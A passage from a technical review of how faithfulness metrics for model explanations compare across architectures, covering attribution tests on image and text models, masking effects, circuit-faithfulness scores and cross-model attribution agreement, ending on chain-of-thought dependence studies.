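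BagNet-33 is the exception, with the smallest loss and by far the highest score. Small effects therefore need not produce a low correlation when a network adds up its evidence region by region. But such a network also satisfies the metric's assumption of independence. BagNet-33's lead over ResNet-50 is therefore due both to a better explanation and to a model that suits attributions and the test.

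### Synthetic birds

The architectures do not rank in the same order on every dataset. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species for *FunnyBirds*. Each species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The researchers can render the same scene without one of these parts, so removing it leaves no blank square. They also removed parts at random from half of the training images, so the networks were trained on incomplete birds too.

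The correct explanation for each picture is partly known, since only the five parts identify the species. To rank the parts by importance, Hesse and colleagues still use the network's output. They remove each part in turn and correlate the logit drops with the attributions summed over each part. They rescale the average rank correlation ρ to (1 + ρ)/2, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
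|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

VGG-16 again scores higher than ResNet-50 with every method. But four of the five methods score higher on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, the opposite of the IDSDS result on photographs. Training the networks a second time changed Integrated Gradients scores by 0.015 to 0.031, much less than the gap of 0.23 for RISE or 0.15 for Grad-CAM. The disagreement must come from the data, the parts or the training, since both tests use single deletions, logits and rank correlations. Neither result alone supports a general claim that transformers are harder to explain.

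The ranking of the methods also differs between networks. The rank correlation is 0.8 between VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 but only 0.1 between VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, however, all five scores lie within 0.06 of each other, so small errors could change the ranking.

With IDSDS, Hesse and colleagues found fairly stable method rankings across the same three architectures. Rankings agreed much less in the eight-backbone benchmark and in the tests behind Meta-Rank. Fine-tuning on images with deleted patches cannot fully explain this difference, because the bird networks were also trained on images with missing parts and their rankings still changed.

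The amount of data probably helps. IDSDS uses 16 deletions on each of 50,000 images, each covering 6.25% of the image. The eight-backbone benchmark used 1,000 images and, for the faithfulness correlation, much smaller deletions. That benchmark also took absolute values of the attributions, a step that cut the best method's IDSDS from 0.255 to 0.125 in Hesse and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50.

The choice of methods also affects how closely the rankings agree, because methods that consistently rank last raise the agreement. The IDSDS comparison includes several variants that do badly, such as those with SmoothGrad. The top of the ranking was less stable. A relative of Grad-CAM tended to lead on networks with high scores, and Integrated Gradients with a random reference image tended to lead on networks with low scores. No study has tested these possible causes separately.

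### Depth and localization

A metric that measures how well an explanation overlaps a known region doesn't use the model's output. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compares explanations with masks of the animal or the diseased tissue in an image, across eleven networks, five attribution methods and three datasets. One of its two metrics selects as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains and measures the share that fall inside it. The other measures whether positive attributions lie inside the mask and negative ones outside.

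Of 90 tests for an effect of model size, 42 found a significant difference. The largest model did best in 11 of these, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the effects were small. On photographs of pets, the deeper network did better with Grad-CAM, with an overlap of 0.411 for ResNet-101 and 0.368 for ResNet-18. With Integrated Gradients, the two were almost equal, at 0.348 and 0.347.

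This result is consistent with the IDSDS finding that larger models do not reliably get better explanations, but it does not reproduce the steady decline with depth. The two studies measure different things, since overlap with a mask, like the pointing game, measures localization rather than faithfulness. The localization scores were also close to chance, which would make an effect of depth hard to detect. The animals fill 29.7% of the average picture, so a random map would have an overlap of about 0.30.

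### Weighting by the size of the attribution

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SaCo, a metric that keeps more information about the attributions than IDSDS does. SaCo sorts the pixels by attribution and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value and records the drop in the predicted class's probability. For each pair of groups, the difference between their attributions counts as positive if the group with the higher attribution causes at least as large a drop, and as negative otherwise. The score is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it runs from −1 to 1.

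Suppose three groups have attributions of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group has a higher attribution and a larger drop than the other two, so SaCo adds the differences in attribution, 3 and 5. The second has a higher attribution than the third but a smaller drop, so SaCo subtracts their difference, 2. The result is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Halving all the drops would not change it.

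A random attribution puts each pair in the right order about half the time, so its expected score is zero. Wu and colleagues measured scores close to zero for random attributions on three image datasets. The best method on ImageNet, which combines attention from all layers with gradients, scored 0.456. Random attributions beat some advanced methods on conventional metrics, including AOPC.

A common zero does not make the other scores comparable. Changing the attributions in the example to 100, 1 and 0 would make SaCo 0.99, even though the groups, their order and the drops stay the same. A model can therefore score higher just because its attributions are concentrated in a few places. SaCo also counts equal drops as agreement, so with one feature per group, any attribution with unequal values, even a random one, gets a perfect 1 on the OR model.

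Calibration can also affect SaCo, which uses probabilities. In a problem with three classes, suppose that deleting one group leaves the target logit ahead of both rivals by 1, while deleting another leaves it ahead of one rival by 0.5 and the other by 10. The target's probabilities are then 0.58 and 0.62, so the first group matters more because deleting it leaves the lower probability. At a temperature of 0.25, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.88, so the second group matters more. IDSDS avoids this by using the logit.

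The ranking of the methods depends on the number of groups. With 5 groups, a variant of LRP scored 0.463 and the attention-based method ATTCAT scored 0.318. With 20 groups, the LRP variant scored 0.228 and ATTCAT scored 0.362. Wu and colleagues averaged these results over three transformers, so their study does not test whether SaCo can compare models.

### Networks with known answers

Correlation metrics still rely on deletions to infer the right explanation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoid this by setting a network's weights by hand. They show that designing the data is not enough, because a trained network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring some of the objects meant to determine the label. Their main hand-built network has 17 layers. It detects certain colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common one. Every pixel of these colours is relevant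 and counts equally.

Precision and recall compare an attribution map directly with the relevant pixels. Precision is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall measures how fully the map covers them. F1, which combines the two, does not depend on the scale of the network's output. Integrated Gradients failed the threshold of 0.5 with a black reference image and passed when the reference had the picture's true background colour. A method that fails is unreliable on at least one network, but a method that passes may still fail on others.

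Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to test the metrics. They ranked attribution methods by F1 and by three perturbation metrics, then calculated the rank correlation between the resulting orders. They repeated the test with a version of the network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
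| Reacts unpredictably to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-n came closest to the true order on both networks. Researchers usually compute it as a correlation between summed attributions and output drops, so this result is evidence for correlation metrics. But it comes from a network that counts pixels, where each relevant pixel adds the same amount to its colour's logit. The test does not cover redundant features, which cause the most trouble for correlations.

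## Do models differ in how they react to masked inputs?

A model's output can fall after masking because the missing words or pixels carried evidence, or because the masked input is out-of-distribution, meaning it looks unlike anything the model saw in training. Perturbation metrics add the two effects together, and the second can be large for one model and small for another. AttributionLab's hand-built network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours is an extreme case of this common problem.

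### The same features with different reactions

The spread linear model from the earlier examples has four features with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose three other models use the same weights and also output 1 on the full input, but react badly to masked inputs. The "halving" model outputs half of what the weights imply whenever any feature is missing. The "brittle" model outputs what the weights imply when one feature is missing, and 0 when two or more are missing. The "collapsing" model outputs 0 whenever any feature is missing.

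The table gives the scores of the correct ranking and of a wrong ranking that removes the weights in the order 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3. The correct ranking's scores are also the limits of the attainable range.

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Wrong ranking, AOPC | Wrong ranking, NAOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant (the original) | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.60 |
| Halving | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.825 | 0.60 |
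| Brittle | 0.850 | 0.775 | 0.850 | 1 |
| Collapsing | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |

The explanation is correct for all four models, but the three fragile models score better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency than the tolerant one. The attainable range is 0.25 for the tolerant model and 0.125, 0.075 and 0 for the fragile ones. Dividing by the null difference doesn't change the scores, because every model's output falls from 1 to 0 when the whole input is masked, so the difference is always 1.

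NAOPC corrects the halving model completely, because halving shifts and stretches the scores of all orderings in the same way. But on the brittle model, only the first removal affects the score, so a ranking with two features in the wrong places still gets a perfect score of 1. Min-max rescaling can therefore cancel a reaction that is the same for every masked input, but not one that depends on how much of the input is missing or which part.

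### Mask tokens and end-of-text tokens

BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to fill in masked words, so their training included mask tokens even before they were fine-tuned as classifiers. GPT-2 was pretrained to predict the next word, and Edin and colleagues replaced words in its inputs with the end-of-text token, which normally separates documents. GPT-2 has similar comprehensiveness and sufficiency on SNLI, like the brittle and collapsing rows of the table, but no study seems to have measured how BERT and GPT-2 react to the same masked texts.

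The closest measurement is in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024), which compares two versions of the language model Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on film-review sentences and the other a general instruction-following version. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replaced the 10 to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution texts as a range across three attribution methods.

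| Replacement | Fine-tuned version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0–0.5 | 93–99 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97–100 |
| Attention to the token switched off | 0–0.1 | 63–81 |
| Token deleted | 0.3–2.3 | 20–81 |
| New text from an editing model | 0.7–1.3 | 1.4–1.7 |

Both versions have the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain this contrast. The near-zero figures for the fine-tuned version need some caution. By construction, about 1% of the original sentences lie above the threshold, so a figure of 0 means that masked sentences scored as more ordinary than real ones. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model's ability to recognize normal text. A second result suggests that the fine-tuned version's predictions are also steadier. The replacement methods ranked the attribution methods similarly on that version but often disagreed on the other.

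### Blacked-out patches in images

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so an experimenter has to fill masked pixels with replacement values. A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token with a code for its position, so the experimenter can drop the tokens for masked patches and run the model on the rest.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards classes that resemble the pattern of black squares, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and they had little to do with the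 image's content once a quarter of it was missing. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. ViT-S was still much more robust than ResNet-50, but less robust than when tokens were dropped, so both the architecture and the removal method matter.

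How a model reacts to masked inputs can determine whether a faithfulness test works. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the model's own LIME explanations did no better than random ones or LIME explanations made for ViT-S. On ViT-S, the model's own explanations clearly did best. After they retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches missing, its own explanations did best there too, so the first results don't show that LIME works only for the transformer.

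Hesse and colleagues provide a fairer comparison of architectures, because they zeroed patches of the same size for every network. Comparing each network's accuracy before and after fine-tuning on images with a deleted patch gives a rough idea of how much of the accuracy loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when the most damaging of 16 patches was deleted.

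| Network | Points lost before fine-tuning | Points lost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.2 | 23.0 | 33% |
| VGG-16 | 35.2 | 25.8 | 27% |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.5 | 18.2 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalization | 33.3 | 25.8 | 23% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 10% |

ResNet-50 lost 10.7 points more than ViT-B/16 before fine-tuning and 4.8 points more afterwards, so the gap shrank by more than half. Some of that improvement may have come from learning to use the rest of the image better, in which case these percentages overestimate the effect of the masked images' strangeness. On the other hand, the test deletes only a sixteenth of the image, while AOPC and deletion curves delete much more.

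*Back to the Baseline* scored attribution methods with nine replacement values and found that rankings by deletion were unreliable on both a ResNet and a vision transformer. Rankings by insertion depended more on the replacement value for the transformer than for the ResNet. The paper attributes this difference to the transformer's architecture and training images.

The masking method can also change the size of the gap in measured faithfulness between two transformers. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains bird classifiers through body parts and correlates the contribution assigned to each part with the effect of removing it. Dropping tokens gives rank correlations of 0.91 for ViT-B and 0.94 for the larger ViT-g. Blanking pixels gives 0.81 and 0.90, which widens the gap from 0.03 to 0.09.

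The shape of the mask also affects how much performance falls. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random pixel removal as a control and found that isolating pixels contributes to the fall, apart from the information they carry. Attribution maps with scattered peaks therefore have an advantage over compact ones. If a method produces scattered maps on one architecture and compact maps on another, this advantage affects the comparison between models.

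Studies still compare raw scores across architectures. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that a small transformer had less than half the deletion area of either family of convolutional networks, and calls it the most faithful. The transformer also had the largest insertion area, so a uniformly worse reaction to masks cannot explain the result. A reaction that depends on the mask's shape could still explain it, because the study used attention maps for the transformer and Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks, and these methods can produce differently shaped masks.

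### Training on masked texts

Hase and colleagues reject the simplest form of the out-of-distribution objection. They argue that the cause of a drop in a single trained model's confidence is clear, because the experimenter replaced some features and that model responded to the replacement. Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect how the model learned to use evidence, when it can also reflect accidents such as the random seed.

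Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, one mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but give the lone mask token 0.3 and 0.7. The importance of "good" is then 0.65 in one run and 0.25 in the other, although both runs learned the same thing about the word.

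To find the least disruptive replacement, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, with ten random seeds for each combination. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens in five ways and measured accuracy. Mask tokens and switching off attention did the least damage. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the third-best option by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa, so a poor choice would penalize one model more than the other. On SST-2, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did.

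Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model produces the most natural text, but accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best option. The new words may add evidence of their own, which would also lower accuracy, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an input is.

To fix this, they add a masked copy of every training text, with 50 to 95% of the tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This raised BERT's accuracy on masked SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between replacement methods. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

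The explanation scores changed much more. The next table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for BERT models with and without this training. "Best found" is the highest score of any method tested, including searches designed to maximize it. For SST-2, "Best found" is the true maximum, because the texts were short enough to try every selection of words.

| Dataset | LIME, standard | LIME, mask-trained | Best found, standard | Best found, mask-trained |
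|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 28.6 |
| SST-2 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 56.3 | 49.3 |

LIME's score falls by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the best attainable score also falls. On SST-2, LIME reaches 93% of the maximum on both kinds of model. On BoolQ, its share of the best known score rises from 71 to 76%. Its share drops noticeably only on SNLI, from 93 to 87%.

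Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes a model's confidence to an extreme. They warn against preferring standard models because these seem "more easily explained". The difference between standard and mask-trained models could also arise because mask training rewards a model for keeping its answer when few words are left, which may teach it to use redundant cues. Removing the top-ranked words would then change its output less, even if masked texts were familiar to the standard model.

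Variation between seeds is harder to judge than the argument implies, because the reported intervals also include variation between the 500 test texts. On Evidence Inference, LIME's comprehensiveness is 47.6 ± 5.7 for standard models and 34.0 ± 4.2 for mask-trained ones. Both intervals are about 12% of the score, so the narrower one does not show that mask training reduces variation between seeds.

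### Retraining for every attribution method

Hooker and colleagues introduced remove and retrain (ROAR) in 2019. The researcher removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every image, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Low accuracy means that the removed pixels held information the new network could not get from the rest. The researcher repeats this for every attribution method and every amount of removal, so eight methods at five levels would require 40 networks per architecture.

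ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, but the attributions explain the original network. Suppose two features are equally informative about the label, and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first feature highest. When that feature is removed, a new network learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so ROAR scores the correct attribution as uninformative. ROAR results for two architectures therefore depend on what each can learn from incomplete data as well as on how faithful its explanations are.

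The masks can also reveal the class. If an attribution method marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network can recognize the outline. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the precise explanation look poor. Hesse and colleagues' IDSDS avoids this by using random deletions. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR scores only large sets of explanations, so it cannot identify the individual inputs that a method explains badly.

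### One round of fine-tuning

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the model once, with random parts of the input missing, and use it to test every attribution method. Their metric also keeps the test inputs close to the ones in fine-tuning. Instead of removing the whole explanation, it removes a random share of it, capped at the largest amount that was missing in training:

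share removed = min(α, β × N / s)

Here α is the intended share of the explanation to remove, β is the largest fraction of the input missing during fine-tuning, N is the number of features and s is the size of the explanation. For an image of 196 patches with an explanation of 98 patches, α = 0.5 would remove 49 patches. If fine-tuning removed at most 10% of each image, the share falls to 0.2 and the test removes 19 patches. The score is the resulting drop in accuracy. A companion score measures the drop from removing features outside the explanation in the same way.

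To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of an attribution method. Noisier versions should be less faithful, so the correct ranking is known in advance. They used Spearman's correlation to compare this ranking with the one each metric produced, both at individual explanation sizes and over all sizes together. F-Fidelity recovered the correct ranking better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. Without fine-tuning or a cap, the accuracy drop sometimes ranked completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

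All the versions in such a test explain the same model, so success does not show that the metric can compare different models. The OR and AND models give a reason to doubt that it can. Suppose an explanation selects x₁ and x₂, and the metric removes one of them at random. The OR model still outputs 1, while the AND model's output falls to 0.3. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the accuracy drop is 0 for the OR model and 1 for the AND model. Removing both features would change both predictions. Removing fewer features keeps the input closer to the training data, but makes the score depend more on how a model combines its features.

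Fine-tuning also leaves some models more sensitive to masked inputs than others. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) measured how far the mix of predicted classes shifts when random features are missing, where 0 means no shift. After retraining on masked inputs, the shift ranged from 0.0007 to 0.027 for a vision transformer on three sets of medical images, and was 0.15 and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical exam questions. The two models were tested on different data, and Sridhar and colleagues write that nobody knows how this bias varies with architecture and dataset.

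### Correcting the outputs or the replacements

Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes less computation than retraining and leaves the model unchanged. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. MCal learns the matrix and constants from pairs of intact and masked inputs, so that the corrected prediction on the masked input matches the original prediction on the intact one. Separate corrections for different amounts of masking work better than a single one. MCal often reduced the shift in predicted classes more than retraining did.

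MCal also improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP on brain scans. This is only weak evidence that the explanations were better, because MCal learns to restore the model's original answer from incomplete inputs, including those that lack the tumour. That would make the drop smaller even if the ranking of the patches stayed the same. If MCal were applied to two models, it could remove a difference in how they react to masks, but also part of a real difference in how much evidence they lost.

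Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead change what replaces the top-ranked words. They train an editing model to rewrite these words as fluent text that favours another label, and record the percentage of tokens it must be allowed to change before the prediction flips. If the prediction has not flipped at 50%, they record 50%.

On SST-2, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor, random rankings require editing 44.6% of the input to flip the fine-tuned Gemma's prediction and 44.8% to flip the instruction-following Gemma's, so the two models are about equally easy to flip. Ranking by gradient size lowers these figures to 33.5% and 41.4%, an improvement of 11.1 points for the fine-tuned model but only 3.4 for the instruction-following one. Strange inputs probably don't explain this difference, because the edited texts resemble normal inputs for both models.

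Even with fluent replacements, the gap between the models' faithfulness scores could come from the models instead of the explanations. Edin and colleagues suspect that metrics based on flipped predictions favour models that rely on few features, because fewer removals are enough to flip their predictions.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given set of interventions, such as masking, within some tolerance. The model must also have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. By this definition, masking tests cannot establish the faithfulness of explanations for an ordinary classifier that was not trained on masked inputs, and comparisons between models depend on the kind and amount of masking in each model's training.

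## Does the problem also affect circuits and written reasoning?

Researchers score circuits and written reasoning, like attributions, by changing something and observing the output. They test a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components, by disabling the other components. To test the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, they remove or alter the text. Both kinds of score depend on the model as well as on the explanation.

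### Circuits for single questions

An edge is a connection between two components of a language model, such as attention heads. To test a circuit, the experimenter leaves its edges intact and replaces the signal on all other edges with the one the model produces for a corrupted question, which lacks the key information. If the circuit contains what the model used, the output should hardly change.

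*Query Circuits* looks for circuits that explain the answer to one question. For multiple-choice questions, its corrupted version keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The normalized faithfulness score (NFS) is

NFS = [L(circuit) − L(model, corrupted question)] / [L(model) − L(model, corrupted question)]

where L measures performance. In the table below, L is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. A circuit that performs like the full model gets 1, and one that performs like the full model on the corrupted question gets 0. The denominator is a null difference with a corrupted question in place of an empty input.

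The table shows three marketing questions answered by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. The last column gives the replacement score that *Query Circuits* proposes.

| Question | Edges in circuit | L, model | L, corrupted question | L, circuit | NFS | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
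| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

For question 1, the numerator is 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26 and the denominator is −0.04 + 0.16 = 0.12, so the score is 2.17 (2.15 with unrounded inputs). The denominator is small because the model does almost as badly on the real question as on the corrupted one. A small denominator makes the score unstable, just as a small null difference does.

A small denominator does not explain every score in the table. On question 2, the model does better without the real question than with it, so the denominator is negative. The circuit therefore scores 1.32 because it does worse than the full model, whereas on question 1 a score above 1 means that the circuit does better. On question 3, the denominator is 0.43, well above zero, and the score is negative because the circuit turns a nearly certain correct answer into a slight preference for the wrong options.

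Averaging does not solve the problem. The mean NFS over 152 astronomy questions still fluctuated widely as the circuits grew. The mean was much steadier on the simple, specially constructed sentences that researchers usually use to study circuits.

The replacement, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF), measures how far the circuit is from the full model in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − NFS|, 1)

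For question 2, this gives 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. For questions 1 and 3, the gap between the circuit's performance and the model's is larger than the denominator, so clipping sets both scores to 0. But the gap is only 0.14 for question 1, compared with 1.09 for question 3. Clipping hides this difference, and the absolute value hides whether a circuit does better or worse than the model.

NDF also keeps the old denominator. With the denominator from question 3, the error of 0.14 on question 1 would give a score of 0.67 instead of 0. So although NDF is bounded, equal errors can still get very different scores on two questions or two models. Measuring L in logits, as *Query Circuits* does in its main experiments, removes one cause of this difference. If one model's logits are all twice another's, the factor of two cancels out of the ratio.

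Some evidence suggests that NDF identifies the better of two circuits for the same question. The researchers took 32 sentences on which GPT-2 Small had a strong gender bias and found ten circuits for each. Switching off the gender-related features in the circuit with the highest NDF reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the circuit with the lowest. This test used only one model, so it cannot show that an NDF of 0.6 means the same thing in two models.

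### A benchmark across four models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, tests four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. It uses the same ratio as NFS, with L as a difference in logits, and takes several steps to make results from different models more alike.

They fix the corrupted version of every question in advance and measure a circuit's size as a share of all the model's edges. They also recommend studying only tasks that a model can do well, which should help avoid small denominators. They score each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The area under the curve of these scores is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025)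 recommends CPR for finding components that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

The table gives the scores of the method that did best on average. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

| Model | CPR | CPR after a sigmoid | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
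| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 3.20 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.08 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Gemma has the best circuits by CPR and the worst by CMD. A circuit can have a CPR above 1 because leaving out components that work against the right answer can make it outperform the full model. The size of this possible gain depends on the model.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have different scales, but they do not rescale by the best and worst values because these are hard to anticipate in a realistic network. On their public leaderboard, they apply a sigmoid to each score before averaging, so that no single model or task dominates. This shrinks the gap between Gemma and Qwen from 1.57 to 0.12. The sigmoid limits the weight of extreme scores, but because it is the same for every model, it does not correct for differences in the range of scores possible for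 each model.

The earlier toy models show why the ratio alone is not enough. If we treat their four features as components and keep the best two, the circuit recovers 0.7 of the output in the spread and AND models, 0.9 in the concentrated model and 1 in the OR model. The scores differ even though the denominator is 1 in all four models and each circuit is the best of its size.

Random circuits are a more stable reference point. Their CPR is between 0.25 and 0.32 for every model and task, and their CMD is between 0.68 and 0.75. These ranges are narrow mostly because of how CPR and CMD are calculated. The largest circuit is the whole model, so it always scores 1. If all the smaller circuits score 0, the only area under the curve is a triangle between 50% and 100% of the edges, with an area of 0.25.

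The calculation also gives small circuits very little weight. Suppose one method's circuits match the model at 0.1% of the edges, while another's are useless up to 2% and match it only at 5% and above. The second method needs circuits fifty times as large, but its CMD is only 0.03 higher. The CMDs of Gemma and Llama differ by the same amount, so a small gap between two models can correspond to a large difference in circuit size.

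Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the model's other edges, where 0.5 is chance. The method that tests every edge individually scored 0.28, although it had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2 Small (0.02). They suspect that the method used too few examples and that testing edges one at a time misses their joint effects. A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will explain another model well.

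### A floor and a ceiling for agreement between models

A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of either model's output, but its highest and lowest plausible values can still vary. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) estimate both limits in *Surrogate Fidelity*, which examines whether attributions from an open model can stand in for those of a closed one, whose internal components outsiders cannot inspect.

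They gave eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ. Each prompt contained instructions, a passage and a question. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". For each pair of models, they computed r², the squared correlation between the two sets of changes. The median over the 55 pairs was 0.451, and the values ranged from 0.031 to 0.826.

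By itself, 0.451 is hard to interpret. Two models could agree just because deleting the question has a large effect on both, whatever the passage contains. To measure how much agreement arises this way, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among similar sentences and recomputed r². The table gives the medians.

| Attributions shuffled among | All sentences | Passage sentences only |
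|---|---|---|
| Not shuffled | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| All sentences | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sentences with the same role and position | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, with the same correct answer | 0.086 | 0.010 |
| The same, with the same answer from each model | 0.175 | 0.017 |

With the ordinary shuffle, the baseline correlation between the two models appears to be zero. With the strictest shuffle, it is 0.175, which is the agreement that can be predicted from a sentence's role and the models' answers alone. Nearly all of this agreement comes from the question, because deleting the question moves both models away from the answers they gave. When only passage sentences are compared, the raw correlation is lower, but it exceeds the baseline by 0.387 instead of 0.276. The lower correlation is therefore better evidence that the models respond to the same content.

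The floor matters even more for a measure of internal change. The distance that a model's internal representation moves when a sentence is deleted agrees between open models with a median r² of 0.843. Shuffling these distances among sentences with the same role and position still gives a floor of 0.681. For passage sentences alone, the agreement is 0.599 and the floor is 0.046.

Running every model five times on the same prompts gives an estimate of the ceiling, the highest r² that noise allows between two models. If each measurement is a stable signal plus independent noise, the correlation between two runs of a model estimates the share of its variance that is signal, and the ceiling for two models is the product of their run-to-run correlations. The open models' results were identical across runs. The run-to-run correlation was 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1, so that pair has the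 lowest ceiling, 0.913. Dividing every pair's r² by its ceiling raises the median only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement between models.

This ceiling covers only noise between runs made close together. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five runs, but those outputs correlated at 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier, presumably because the hosted model had changed. The ceiling also does not show how closely two models' attributions would agree if both were explained perfectly, since the models may actually use different sentences.

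Missing data had a much larger effect than noise. The hosted models return only the 19 most likely tokens, so "true" or "false" can be missing from the list when a model is nearly certain. Chlenski and colleagues leave out these cases. When they instead filled the gaps with extreme values, the median r² between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165, a drop they call an artifact of the filled-in values. But leaving these cases out removes the sentences on which the hosted models are most confident.

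A case study shows how much the choice of floor can change the interpretation. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time. This is far above the 29% expected from choosing at random, but much closer to the 63% achieved without any model by choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

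### Written reasoning and accuracy

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models depend on these steps by asking each question with and without the chain of thought and counting how often the answer stayed the same. They argued that if the answer usually stayed the same, there was little reason to trust the reasoning as an explanation, because the model would have given that answer without it. In one family of proprietary models, the answer depended most on the reasoning at 13 billion parameters and less in both smaller and larger models.

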